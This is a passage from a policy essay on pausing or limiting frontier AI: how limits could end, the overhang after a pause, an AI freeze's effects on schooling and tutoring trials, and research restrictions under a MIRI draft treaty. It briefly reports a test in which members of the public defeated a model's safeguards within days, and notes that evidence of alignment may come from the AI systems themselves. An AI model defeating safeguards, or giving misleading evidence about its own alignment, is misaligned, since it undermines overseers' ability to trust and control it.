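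These categories are one researcher's judgement, and the reversible failures can cause the irreversible ones. If a government refuses inspections for three years and then changes its mind, inspectors can enter its data centres at once, but they can't undo what it trained in the meantime. Barnett also thinks nobody would recognise the point of no return beforehand, because nobody knows how many missing chips are too many or can tell before training what a model will be able to do.

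He therefore recommends preparations that would cost relatively little even if governments never imposed a limit. New chips could report their location and stop working if they didn't. Small customers could rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips, and exporting countries could keep chip-making equipment out of states unlikely to accept inspections.

### Who decides that a limit can end

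Proposals for limits usually cover how a limit would start in much more detail than how it would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for precedents in eight sets of international agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them names an achievement that would end the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member can leave. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences that the treaty prohibited.

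Finke graded possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit. In the table, "accuracy" means how well a condition would show that the danger had fallen, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it would leave each state.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
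| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

The most accurate condition for ending the limit is hard to apply. A council of experts could estimate whether ending it would raise the risk of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might disagree with the estimate or care more about another danger, such as unemployment. The council could instead judge a narrower question, such as whether a model withstands attempts to misuse it. Finke describes one such test, in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours on a protected system and none defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A council that had certified the system after the first test would soon have had to withdraw its approval.

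Everyone with a stake would try to influence the decision on whether to relax the limit. AI companies would work hard to meet the wording of a condition, whether or not they had reduced the danger behind it. If relaxation depended on a period without incidents, an opponent could cause an incident. Such a period would also provide little evidence about stronger models not yet built. In Plan A, much of the evidence that alignment is solved would come from the AI systems themselves. People would need good reasons to trust that evidence before using it to justify handing over power.

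Finke would postpone the hardest decision, which is when to relax the limit. Under his plan, NATO's members and China would limit the computation used in training for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the governments would have to approve them. If they couldn't agree within the five years, they could extend the limit for two more years or let it end. Waiting would give the organisation time to see how safety research progressed under the limit, but the governments might still have the same disagreement five years later.

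A member could also leave in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to compete. He chose four months because nobody has built a frontier data centre much faster than that, so the members could respond before the outsider finished one. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a secret breach because the notice gives the other members time to prepare, but it could still end the agreement if they all left too.

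### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Critics of a pause often point to the overhang that would build up while training is on hold. In Gan's example, the leader at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If it first pauses for 36 months while its computing power doubles every six months, it restarts with 64 times as much and makes the same progress in 3.6 months. With a five-year pause at the same starting point, Gan's formula gives about one month. Regulators would have very little time to notice a problem and react.

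One reply is that people can use the pause to make the later jump safer. In Gan's model, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 2.3% after a joint 36-month pause, because both countries do safety research throughout. But this result follows largely from how the model counts risk. It adds the risk of training stronger AI for each step in capability, however quickly the steps follow one another, and the risk of using dangerous AI for each month it is in use. A sudden jump therefore looks safer than a gradual rise only because it is over sooner, so the 2.3% would not reassure someone who worries that people can't correct mistakes during a jump.

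The hardwired pause would address the cause more directly by limiting chips as well as training. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, but inference-only chips would add little to the overhang. Better methods could still build up during the pause.

Governments could also lift a limit in steps, as Finke suggests doing with the compute threshold. Plan A's moving ceiling would have a similar effect. Either approach works only while the agreement holds. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so if the agreement collapsed during the pause, both sides would resume the race with far more computing power than they had when they joined. A fixed expiry date carries a similar risk, because developers who were confident that nobody would renew the limit could spend the last year preparing for the largest training run they could afford.

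### When a temporary limit becomes permanent

A limit without an expiry date avoids that rush, but it may never end. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could veto a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues also want an expert consensus on how to align superintelligence, and experts may never reach one. National limits can also be hard to lift. A deadlocked Congress, for example, would leave Sanders's data-centre moratorium in place.

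Companies with approved models would also benefit from keeping the limit, because no better models could compete with theirs, and a country in the lead would stay there. Officials would be cautious about lifting it because the public would blame them for a disaster that followed, while few people would blame them for a medicine that nobody had invented.

Whether this objection is serious depends on how dangerous one thinks the unbuilt AI would be. Aguirre and others want some kinds of AI never to be built, so they intend the limit to be permanent. Astral Codex Ten, like Carlsmith, weighs the risk from AI against other dangers that AI might reduce, and expects waiting to become the more dangerous choice after decades rather than centuries.

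Finke's plan protects against a permanent limit by making it expire unless the members agree to extend it. But a government that wanted to resume the race could refuse to extend it, even if nobody had yet found a way to make more capable AI safe.

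## Schools: what would be taught and examined

A child who started secondary school in England in September 2026, aged 11, will take GCSEs (the national exams at 16) in 2031 and could leave school in 2033. A six-week delay to one company's next model makes little difference to her, but a five-year pause like the one in Plan A, if it began now, would last beyond her GCSEs.

A pupil's schooling could go in one of three directions: AI may keep improving, governments may freeze it at today's level and leave everyone free to use it, or governments may freeze it while schools also restrict what pupils can use in class. In all three cases, the pupil can probably use a capable chatbot at home, since most proposals leave existing models in use. Nobody has followed a pupil through a whole school career with such tools, so claims about schooling in 2033 are inferences, mostly from short trials.

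### Planning a curriculum around AI

England's most recent curriculum review began in July 2024, and schools are due to start teaching the resulting curriculum in September 2028. Reforms often reach one year group at a time. French-speaking Belgium began reforming lower secondary education with the first year, in 2026–27, according to Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems.

AI rankings change much faster. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, roughly 37 models would take the lead during a five-year curriculum.

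Most of those changes wouldn't matter to a 14-year-old, because a model can take the lead by a very small margin. The total gain over five years matters more. If the length of task AI can complete doubled every four months, it would double 15 times in five years. AI that could handle a one-hour task when officials approved the curriculum would then handle a task of 32,768 (2¹⁵) hours, or about 16 years of a full-time job. The trend could slow or the measure could stop meaning much, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. But even one doubling a year would raise the one hour to 32, most of a working week. Officials can't write one list of useful skills that suits both outcomes.

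Under a freeze, the approved models would stay the same, so an education ministry could test them on every subject, publish what they get wrong and train teachers once. People would still find new uses for the models and write better software around them, so what schools need to teach would change a little. Timing is a bigger problem. If a ministry began revising its curriculum when a five-year pause started, and took as long as England is taking, pupils would get the new curriculum less than a year before the pause ended.

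Schools can partly avoid the problem by keeping particular products out of the curriculum. Eurydice describes Danish recommendations that schools use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) only where it suits an educational purpose, and that they discuss with pupils when they may use it in each subject. That advice would hold in any of the three cases, but a lesson on one chatbot's typical mistakes would be out of date within months unless AI were frozen.

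### What trials of AI tutors found

The best-known warning comes from a trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised it with the help assigned to their group, and then everyone took an exam without help.

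One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base, which worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but followed teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers. The researchers also gave it the correct solutions.

| Group | Practice score, compared with the textbook group | Exam score without AI, compared with the textbook group |
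|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, Dolan (2026) reports that most GPT Base users just asked for the answer, which the chatbot got right only 51% of the time. Pupils copied the mistakes and still believed they had learned as much as everyone else. GPT Tutor users thought they had learned more than the textbook group, but their exam scores were no better.

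Unlike the other chatbot, GPT Tutor had the correct answers and withheld them from pupils, so the trial can't show which difference prevented the harm. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a pupil who copied from one would at least see correct methods, but she still wouldn't have practised them. Better models would therefore probably remove only part of the harm, though testing this would take a similar trial with a current model. The original trial also covered only about 15% of one semester's mathematics at a single school.

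Other trials have found gains. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, with pupils' usual revision. Pupils with the tutor averaged 13.95 marks on the final test and the others 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). That would put the average tutored pupil ahead of about 63% of the comparison group. However, only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test also took the last one, and more dropped out of the comparison group (33.2%) than the tutored group (27.7%). The trial would understate the benefit if the pupils who left the comparison group were mostly weak, and overstate it if they were mostly strong.

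*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) makes a stricter comparison, between an AI tutor and human ones. Google and the mathematics platform Eedi ran the trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools, using LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, to tutor pupils by chat on Eedi's platform. Pupils who had LearnLM's help later solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. Tutors praised the questions LearnLM drafted, and several said they had picked up new teaching methods from it. The trial was small, and the companies that ran it sell or supply the technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

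But pupils mostly use ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use AI, and nearly all who did used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed AI for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That is 0.28 SD, but the test had only five questions, so the gain was about a third of a question per student. A week later the advantage was 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD, with weaker statistical evidence.

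Some of the gain on the first test may come from rule-breaking rather than learning. Students with AI were more likely to break the rules during that test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

How students used AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Among those who used it, 61% mainly had it explain things and 9% had it do the work. Students who had it do the work submitted essays that scored 1.50 SD above those of students without AI, but a week later, writing unaided, they scored 0.14 SD below the students without AI. This group probably contained only six or seven students, and they chose how to use AI, so they may have differed from the others to begin with. The pattern still fits the Turkish result.

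Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 earlier experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of these tested restricted systems or supervised use, such as teacher-guided sessions with Microsoft's Copilot in Nigerian after-school classes, so the average is a better guide to what a school could achieve with a well-designed tutor than to what happens when a teenager uses a chatbot at home.

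Pupils might lose less of this benefit under a freeze than the speed of AI progress suggests. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools studies of university students, found no significant difference between learning with GPT-3.5 and learning with GPT-4, although GPT-4 is much better at reasoning. One possible reason is that coursework rarely needed the extra ability. Both models are far behind today's, and the result doesn't prove that there was no difference. But in the Turkish trial, changing how GPT-4 behaved, without changing the model, eliminated a 17% loss.

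Freezing AI would also make the research more useful. The Turkish trial appeared in a journal in 2025, about a year and a half after the pupils had used GPT-4, and by then schools could choose much stronger models. Under a freeze, a school could buy the same tutor that researchers had tested, and researchers could follow its users for several years.

### What a pupil would still need to know

Of the purposes of schooling, preparing pupils for work depends most on whether AI keeps improving. The Norwegian government's *Teknologi og omstilling* (2025), a secretariat's paper on how technology will affect schools, expects generative AI to spread throughout society and become a tool in many occupations. If AI keeps improving, schools can't know which tasks people will still do when today's first-year pupils leave, so training pupils narrowly for any of those tasks would be risky. A freeze would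 give employers time to settle which tasks they leave to AI, and schools could then prepare pupils for the resulting jobs. Restricting AI in schools wouldn't change what employers want, so pupils would still have to learn to use it before they left.

Citizenship lessons would change too. Voters already need to judge text, images and videos that AI may have produced. Tips for spotting them go out of date as AI improves, so if progress continued, schools would do better to teach pupils to check where a claim comes from. Under a freeze, voters would also have to decide whether to keep it, which they could hardly do sensibly without knowing roughly how AI works and what the freeze was preventing.

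Of the purposes of schooling, personal development depends least on what AI can do. People learn the piano even though they will never play as well as the pianists on recordings, and a pupil can gain from writing a poor essay because writing it makes her work out what she thinks. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, the case for teaching writing and mathematics rests more on personal development.

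The table gives the most likely consequences for what schools teach and test. All of it is inference.

| | AI keeps improving | AI frozen, pupils free to use it | AI frozen and restricted in schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic knowledge | Needed to judge AI's answers, though its errors become rarer and harder to spot | Teachers can concentrate on subjects where the models are known to fail | Pupils memorise and practise without AI |
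| Writing | Mainly a way of learning to think | Pupils also learn a lasting method of drafting and editing with AI | Pupils write unaided first and use AI in later years |
| Mathematics | More weight on setting up a problem and checking the result | The same, with tools that don't change | More practice by hand |
| Judging AI output | Advice on typical errors soon expires | Advice stays valid for years | Teachers demonstrate it, but pupils practise less |
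| Examinations | Supervised; tasks that allow AI need constant replacement | Supervised; tasks that allow AI can last for years | Supervised, mostly without AI |

The usual argument for teaching facts that a chatbot can supply is that people need them to notice its mistakes. The Turkish pupils' results support this, since they accepted wrong answers about half the time in a subject they hadn't yet mastered. But the argument weakens as models improve. If a chatbot made one mistake in a thousand answers, few schools would spend years preparing pupils to find it. A freeze would keep the argument as strong as it is now. Schools could also give other reasons for teaching basic knowledge, such as that a pupil who knows nothing about a subject can't think of a good question to ask.

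### Why homework would not recover

Teachers have used homework both as practice and as proof that a pupil can do the work. A freeze wouldn't restore the proof, because existing models can do most of what schools set. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, a 2024 study of university courses, found that unsupervised assignments were already vulnerable to the models of the time. It recommended that courses that mainly test factual knowledge consider returning to in-person exams. Even a treaty that froze AI at the GPT-4 level, as PauseAI proposes, therefore wouldn't make take-home essays reliable proof of a pupil's ability.

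*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the largest study of how practice in mathematics has changed, used ALEKS, an online platform for pupils from the fifth grade (about age 10) to college. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto, who work for the platform's owner, McGraw Hill, carried it out with Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student in California. They compared word problems, which a pupil can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require drawing on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school pupils. Fifth-graders showed no detectable change.

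The platform also runs college placement tests, which students can take with or without supervision. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that after ChatGPT's release, students got more word problems right on unsupervised tests but fewer on supervised ones, where the share of correct answers fell from about 80% to 60%. Supervised results on graph problems held up. If the pandemic or worse teaching had caused the fall, results on graph problems should have fallen too.

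The size of that fall is uncertain. FutureEd also describes it as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds of a correct answer. Going from 80% to 60% cuts the share of correct answers by a quarter, but it cuts the odds by more than 60%, from 4:1 to 1.5:1. A 25% cut in the odds would lower the share only from 80% to 75%. The researchers also couldn't see whether students used AI, and no journal has yet reviewed the paper.

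Study time may explain why the ALEKS results look so much worse than those of the trial with undergraduates. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups of undergraduates the same 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of it writing and more reading. On ALEKS, students could stop as soon as they had an answer. A chatbot can therefore make each minute of study more productive and still reduce learning if pupils study for fewer minutes.

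Schools could respond by having pupils do more of their graded work in class or explain it aloud, but both take up teaching time. Homework could continue as ungraded practice, although a pupil who would rather finish quickly would then have even less reason to do it. If AI keeps improving, pupils may be able to use it even for the graph problems, because an AI agent that can operate a web page could draw the graph itself.

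China has gone further and restricted AI chatbots during an exam. About 13.4 million candidates registered for the national university entrance exam, the gaokao, in June 2025 (Fortune, 2025). From 7 to 10 June, Alibaba's Qwen refused to answer questions about photographs of test papers, and ByteDance's Doubao rejected such photographs as breaking its rules. Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi had similar restrictions, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025), which adds that some university students also lost access.

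The companies restricted exam assistance features again during the 2026 gaokao. ByteDance said beforehand that Doubao would stay available with some functions restricted, according to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* reports that state television announced the controls would apply at set times. None of these reports gives figures for cheating before and after the restrictions.

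The shutdown worked as a restriction on use because everyone takes the exam on the same days and a few large companies run the popular chatbots. Examiners already ban phones and other devices from the hall, so the shutdown only backed up that ban. It couldn't stop anyone from running a downloaded model, and no government could switch off the country's chatbots every evening while pupils did their homework. *It's time our exams caught up with the future* (2025), a commentary from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, treats the shutdown as a reason to change the exams.

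### Restrictions already in schools

Several school systems began restricting AI in the second half of 2026, without waiting for any limit on its development.

| Place | Pupils affected | What remains allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, from August 2026 | Ages 6–13, who should generally not use AI | Cautious use under supervision at 14–16; lessons in appropriate use at 17–19 |
| New York City, 2026–27 | Everyone up to eighth grade (about age 13) | Teachers' own use; AI literacy classes and supervised trials in high schools |
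| Los Angeles, 2026–27 | All grades, on devices the district provides | Teachers' own use; a curriculum about AI is in preparation |

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that AI tempts young children to skip important steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics, according to The Straits Times' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in primary school*. He was also responding to results that had been declining since about 2015, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*. He partly blames phones and screens, and AI can't be the main cause because the decline began well before ChatGPT.

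New York's moratorium covers nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the city's enrolment, according to Klein's *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026) reports that the city is also recommending limits on screen time and removing software it considers unnecessary for learning. The city prohibits companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, in every grade. Los Angeles will keep its block in place while the district writes its policy. Officials there want pupils to learn that AI's answers can be wrong, according to Hindustan Times' *Another big AI ban hits US schools*.

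A school district can block a website on its own laptops, but companies are building AI into search engines, word processors and educational software. According to *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), turning it off across a whole district is very difficult and may be impossible. Pupils can also use AI on their phones at home, so restrictions can protect class time much better than homework.

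None of the three has published measured effects on learning. New York says it will spend the year studying how AI affects pupils before deciding what to do next, according to Digital Trends' *Schools are embracing AI. New York City just banned it*. It will have trouble getting a clear answer, because it restricted AI for every younger pupil at once and changed the screen-time guidance in the same year. If the city had first restricted AI in a random half of its schools, it could have compared them with the other half.

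Other governments are doing the opposite. The United Arab Emirates made AI a compulsory subject from kindergarten to the final year of school in 2025–26, and German education ministers have called a ban "unrealistic and untenable", The Decoder reports. At least 37 American states have published guidance on AI in schools, but they define AI literacy differently.

### Whether restrictions protect weaker pupils or hold them back

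The case for restriction is strongest where pupils can't judge how AI is affecting them. The Turkish pupils didn't notice that they had learned less, so telling them to use AI responsibly might not have helped. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* argues, without measuring it, that primary pupils are probably even worse at checking a chatbot's answers because they are still learning to monitor their own thinking.

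However, most of these policies don't focus on the age group with the largest measured harm. On ALEKS, fifth-graders showed no change, middle-school pupils showed a small one, and high-school pupils showed a large decline. New York restricts the two younger groups but lets some high-school pupils use AI in class, while Los Angeles covers all three groups. Supporters of New York's policy could reply that younger children hadn't started using chatbots much, and that habits are easier to prevent than to break. That may be true, but the ALEKS results can't confirm it.

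Critics worry that if schools ban AI, access to it will depend on a pupil's family. A pupil with a quiet room, a paid subscription and a parent who knows how to use AI can still have a good tutor every evening. If such tutoring raises results by 0.19 SD, the average in the pooled experiments, and only richer pupils get it, the gap between rich and poor will be 0.19 SD wider than if schools gave everyone the tutor. But if richer pupils mostly have AI do their homework, they learn less, and the gap may narrow. Whether a ban increases inequality therefore depends on how pupils use AI at home, which surveys measure poorly.

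There is some evidence that AI use differs between groups. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) found that more than 80% of students at one selective American college were using AI for their studies within two years of ChatGPT's release, and that uptake varied with subject, background and grades. Men were more likely than women to use it to support their work, by 8.0 percentage points, and to do the work for them, by 9.5 points. Students at such a college are a poor guide to 12-year-olds, but the result shows that groups with the same access to AI can still use it differently.

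A school could also provide a restricted tutor instead of banning AI. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* studied AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged pupils with poor results. The system was not allowed to supply answers and focused on study strategies and reflection. It appeared to help pupils manage their own learning. In a draft of the conclusions on teachers that EU ministers approved in May 2026, the Council of the EU hoped that AI could reveal gaps in a pupil's knowledge early, but warned that dependence on it might gradually weaken critical thinking.

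Combining a freeze with a restricted tutor for every pupil would probably do more for equality than either a freeze or a ban alone. If AI keeps improving, families who can pay for the newest model may stay ahead of whatever the school provides. Under a freeze, the school can catch up, and old models should get cheaper to run as chips and software improve. This is also inference. Richer families would still have more time and better advice. A strict ban in schools would give up this advantage of the freeze, because poorer pupils would have no tutor to help them catch up.

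### Effort and choice of subject

Pupils' expectations of AI may affect them before its abilities do. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) reports interviews with students in an introductory programming course. Six doubted whether assignments were worth the effort when AI could produce similar work faster. One worried about being replaced because AI already knew the fundamentals the student was still learning. Seven still thought programming knowledge was essential. Interviews with a small group can't show how common either view is, or whether the students who doubted worked less.

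Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* reports that, in an October 2025 survey, 42% of American bachelor's students and 56% of those on shorter associate degrees had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing subject because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports from the same survey that only 16% said they had changed, including 21% of men and 12% of women. The share who had changed was highest in vocational subjects (26%) and technology (25%).

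Students often change subject for several reasons at once, and a survey can't show what they would have done without AI. But their expectations about jobs plausibly matter. The Federal Reserve (2025) cites earlier studies in which local changes in demand for particular occupations affected related programmes at two-year colleges.

Better evidence on younger pupils is coming. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* plans to give about 750 high-school pupils information about AI and compare their choices with those of another 750. In Switzerland, *AI, Automation, and Continuous Learning in Career Choices* asks pupils aged about 15 to choose between imaginary jobs that differ in salary, risk of automation, use of AI and need for further training. *Adapting to AI*, due to end in 2036, will link what American undergraduates learn about AI and jobs to their university records,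 which could show whether students who say they will change what they study actually do so.

A freeze would probably affect which subjects students choose more than how hard they work. The discouraged programming students were reacting to what AI can already do, and a freeze wouldn't remove that ability. Someone choosing a subject is guessing what AI will be able to do when she looks for her first job, and a freeze could make that guess much easier if she believed it would last. For a 16-year-old choosing her subjects now, a five-year pause would end at about the time she finished university.

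## Universities, research and professional training

A strict enough limit could make parts of computer science illegal to study by the time today's 16-year-olds reach university. Pacing would hardly affect universities, because it applies to training runs that very few of them can afford. But Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty restricts research as well as training, and makes no exception for academics.

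Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computation can't last without such restrictions, because better methods would allow more capable models to be trained below the threshold. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors might get little warning of another such advance.

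### What the draft restricts

Article VIII would restrict research on training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or far cheaper to train, and on ways to train a model across scattered sites that inspectors don't monitor. The other restricted topics are the manufacture of AI chips and the design of faster or more efficient ones. Research on particular applications would remain unrestricted, and the draft encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks.

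The treaty's technical body would have a Research Controls division with a representative from every member state. The division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the researcher's government monitored it and let the division see it. Prohibited research would have to stop, and member states couldn't fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The ban covers all these activities so that nobody can evade it by dividing a project between countries, for example by hiring someone in one country to operate chips in another.

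The division could redraw these boundaries, including at a researcher's request, subject to the same vetoes and 30-day emergency rule as changes to the compute thresholds. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions might eventually cover fields such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics (mapping the connections between neurons), which could limit the work of a few neuroscientists.

Each state would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Anyone who discovered a prohibited method by accident would report it through a secure channel instead of publishing it. When American and Chinese officials interviewed a researcher, the researcher's own government could send an observer to prevent misconduct. The officials could also track where researchers work. Non-disclosure agreements couldn't stop researchers from reporting violations, and those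 who did would be protected, along with their families, from dismissal and prosecution. The draft offers informants no reward, because other governments might see rewards as paying people to betray their country.

Monitoring academics would be a much larger job than monitoring the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, compared with roughly 5,000 technical staff at those companies. Interviewing each attendee once a year would mean about 280 interviews every working day. Officials would have to concentrate on the few hundred people who may be critical to frontier development, and could easily overlook an unknown doctoral student with a good idea.

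Barnett points out that interviews would also fail if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate. A state might keep inspectors out of its classified research programmes, and its rivals would then suspect a secret AI project even if none existed. There are few leading researchers, though, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret project would struggle to hide their absence. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, interviewing people would reveal much less.

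### A machine-learning department under the draft

The table applies the draft's text to a university department. These are inferences, because the division would make the actual decisions and doesn't exist.

| Activity | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Courses in statistics, programming and AI ethics | Continue | They aren't restricted topics |
| A class that trains a small language model with textbook methods | Probably continues | It uses little computation and no new method |
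| A seminar on new ways to make training cheaper | Stops if the topic is prohibited | The ban includes teaching |
| A thesis on finding tumours in scans | Continues | It concerns one application |
| A thesis on cutting the cost of training general models tenfold | Stops, or continues under monitoring if classed as controlled | It would dramatically reduce the computation needed |
| A thesis on training one diagnostic model across several hospitals | Needs a ruling | It is medical, but the method could help developers avoid inspection |
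| A thesis on training general models to be more honest | Needs a ruling | The method might also make them more capable |
| A paper testing how well existing models translate Welsh | Continues | It doesn't change any model |
| A paper on a more efficient AI chip | Stops, or continues under monitoring | Chip design is restricted |

The amount of computation matters less here than it does for companies. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP needed to train a language model at six times its parameters times the tokens it reads. A class that trained a model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens would use

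6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is more than 8,000 times below the reporting threshold. But if a student used the same small model to test a much cheaper training method, the experiment would be restricted research, however little computation it took. The tumour thesis has the opposite problem. Its topic is free, but a run above 10²² FLOP would need approval and could use only methods on a list kept by the technical body, unless the body had exempted medical work.

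People would argue over the word "dramatically". A method that cut training costs by 5% would probably be legal on its own, yet fourteen such methods used together would halve the cost. The division could accept this gradual decline in cost or restrict small improvements too, but restricting them would affect many more theses.

Article VIII also leaves unclear whether universities could teach existing knowledge. The transformer has been public since 2017, and banning lectures about it would achieve little. The article restricts research that would advance AI, which suggests that teachers could keep using old textbooks, but it doesn't expressly exempt published methods. Courses on prompting are another unclear case. The article restricts training methods, and prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, but the accompanying commentary also supports restricting better methods for running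 models, so a cautious university would ask before offering such a course.

### Earlier attempts to control knowledge

Scientists voluntarily paused some genetic research before the Asilomar meeting that critics of the AI industry often cite. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. They still ruled out the riskiest experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

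The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded in 1976, and began relaxing them within a few years because the feared accidents hadn't happened. Researchers broke the rules at least once. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that hadn't yet been certified as safe, and later destroyed the material. Even so, Asilomar is a success for voluntary restraint, though over a short period and with few commercial interests at stake.

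American law on nuclear secrets has lasted much longer. Since 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has counted as "restricted data" from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a secret document. In 1979 a judge stopped The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law is constitutional.

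The law is still in force, but it hasn't kept the basic ideas secret. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists to design a bomb using only public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they lacked the plutonium to build it. Controlling the material has probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons more than secrecy has, and restrictions on AI research would similarly depend on controlling chips.

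Encryption software needs no rare material. US export law treated strong encryption as a weapon, and in 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency warned that presenting new work at a conference might break the law. Stanford professor Martin Hellman gave two of his students' talks himself because the university's lawyers doubted they could protect the students. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but did not charge him.

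Homeland Security News Wire describes the government's encryption policy in the 1990s as an attempt to build a consensus, but many researchers and companies opposed it. The government took encryption off its list of weapons in 1996 and dropped most of the remaining export restrictions in 2000. The controls delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products but couldn't stop the methods from spreading.

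Restrictions on pathogen research have mostly been temporary. After two teams made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets, a US advisory board asked them in December 2011 to leave out details that could help others repeat the work. The board reversed its position within months, and journals published both papers in 2012. Flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause on such experiments in January 2012, but the pause ended up lasting a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It exempted some projects within months and lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review process. The funding pause applied only to researchers who depended on federal money. Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous pathogen research in May 2025.

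A ban on AI research would need to last longer than the pauses in biology. AI research is also more like encryption than bomb-making, because someone can describe a better training method in a few pages. Chip controls would offer some of the protection that plutonium controls provide when bomb designs leak, but only while dangerous training needs large clusters.

### Academic freedom and the law

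A research ban restricts speech as well as experiments, which makes it legally vulnerable in the United States. Courts there rarely let the government block a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed it would damage national security. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs on his course website, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A treaty wouldn't solve the problem, since according to the lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), an international agreement can't override constitutional rights. Germany's constitution explicitly protects research and teaching.

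Supporters could reply that a method for building superintelligence is much more dangerous than a history book. The judge in the Progressive case accepted a similar argument about the hydrogen bomb. But that case concerned one article about an existing weapon, while the AI rules would restrict whole topics because of a danger that many experts dispute. An American court would probably want stronger evidence of that danger before it upheld a general ban on publishing.

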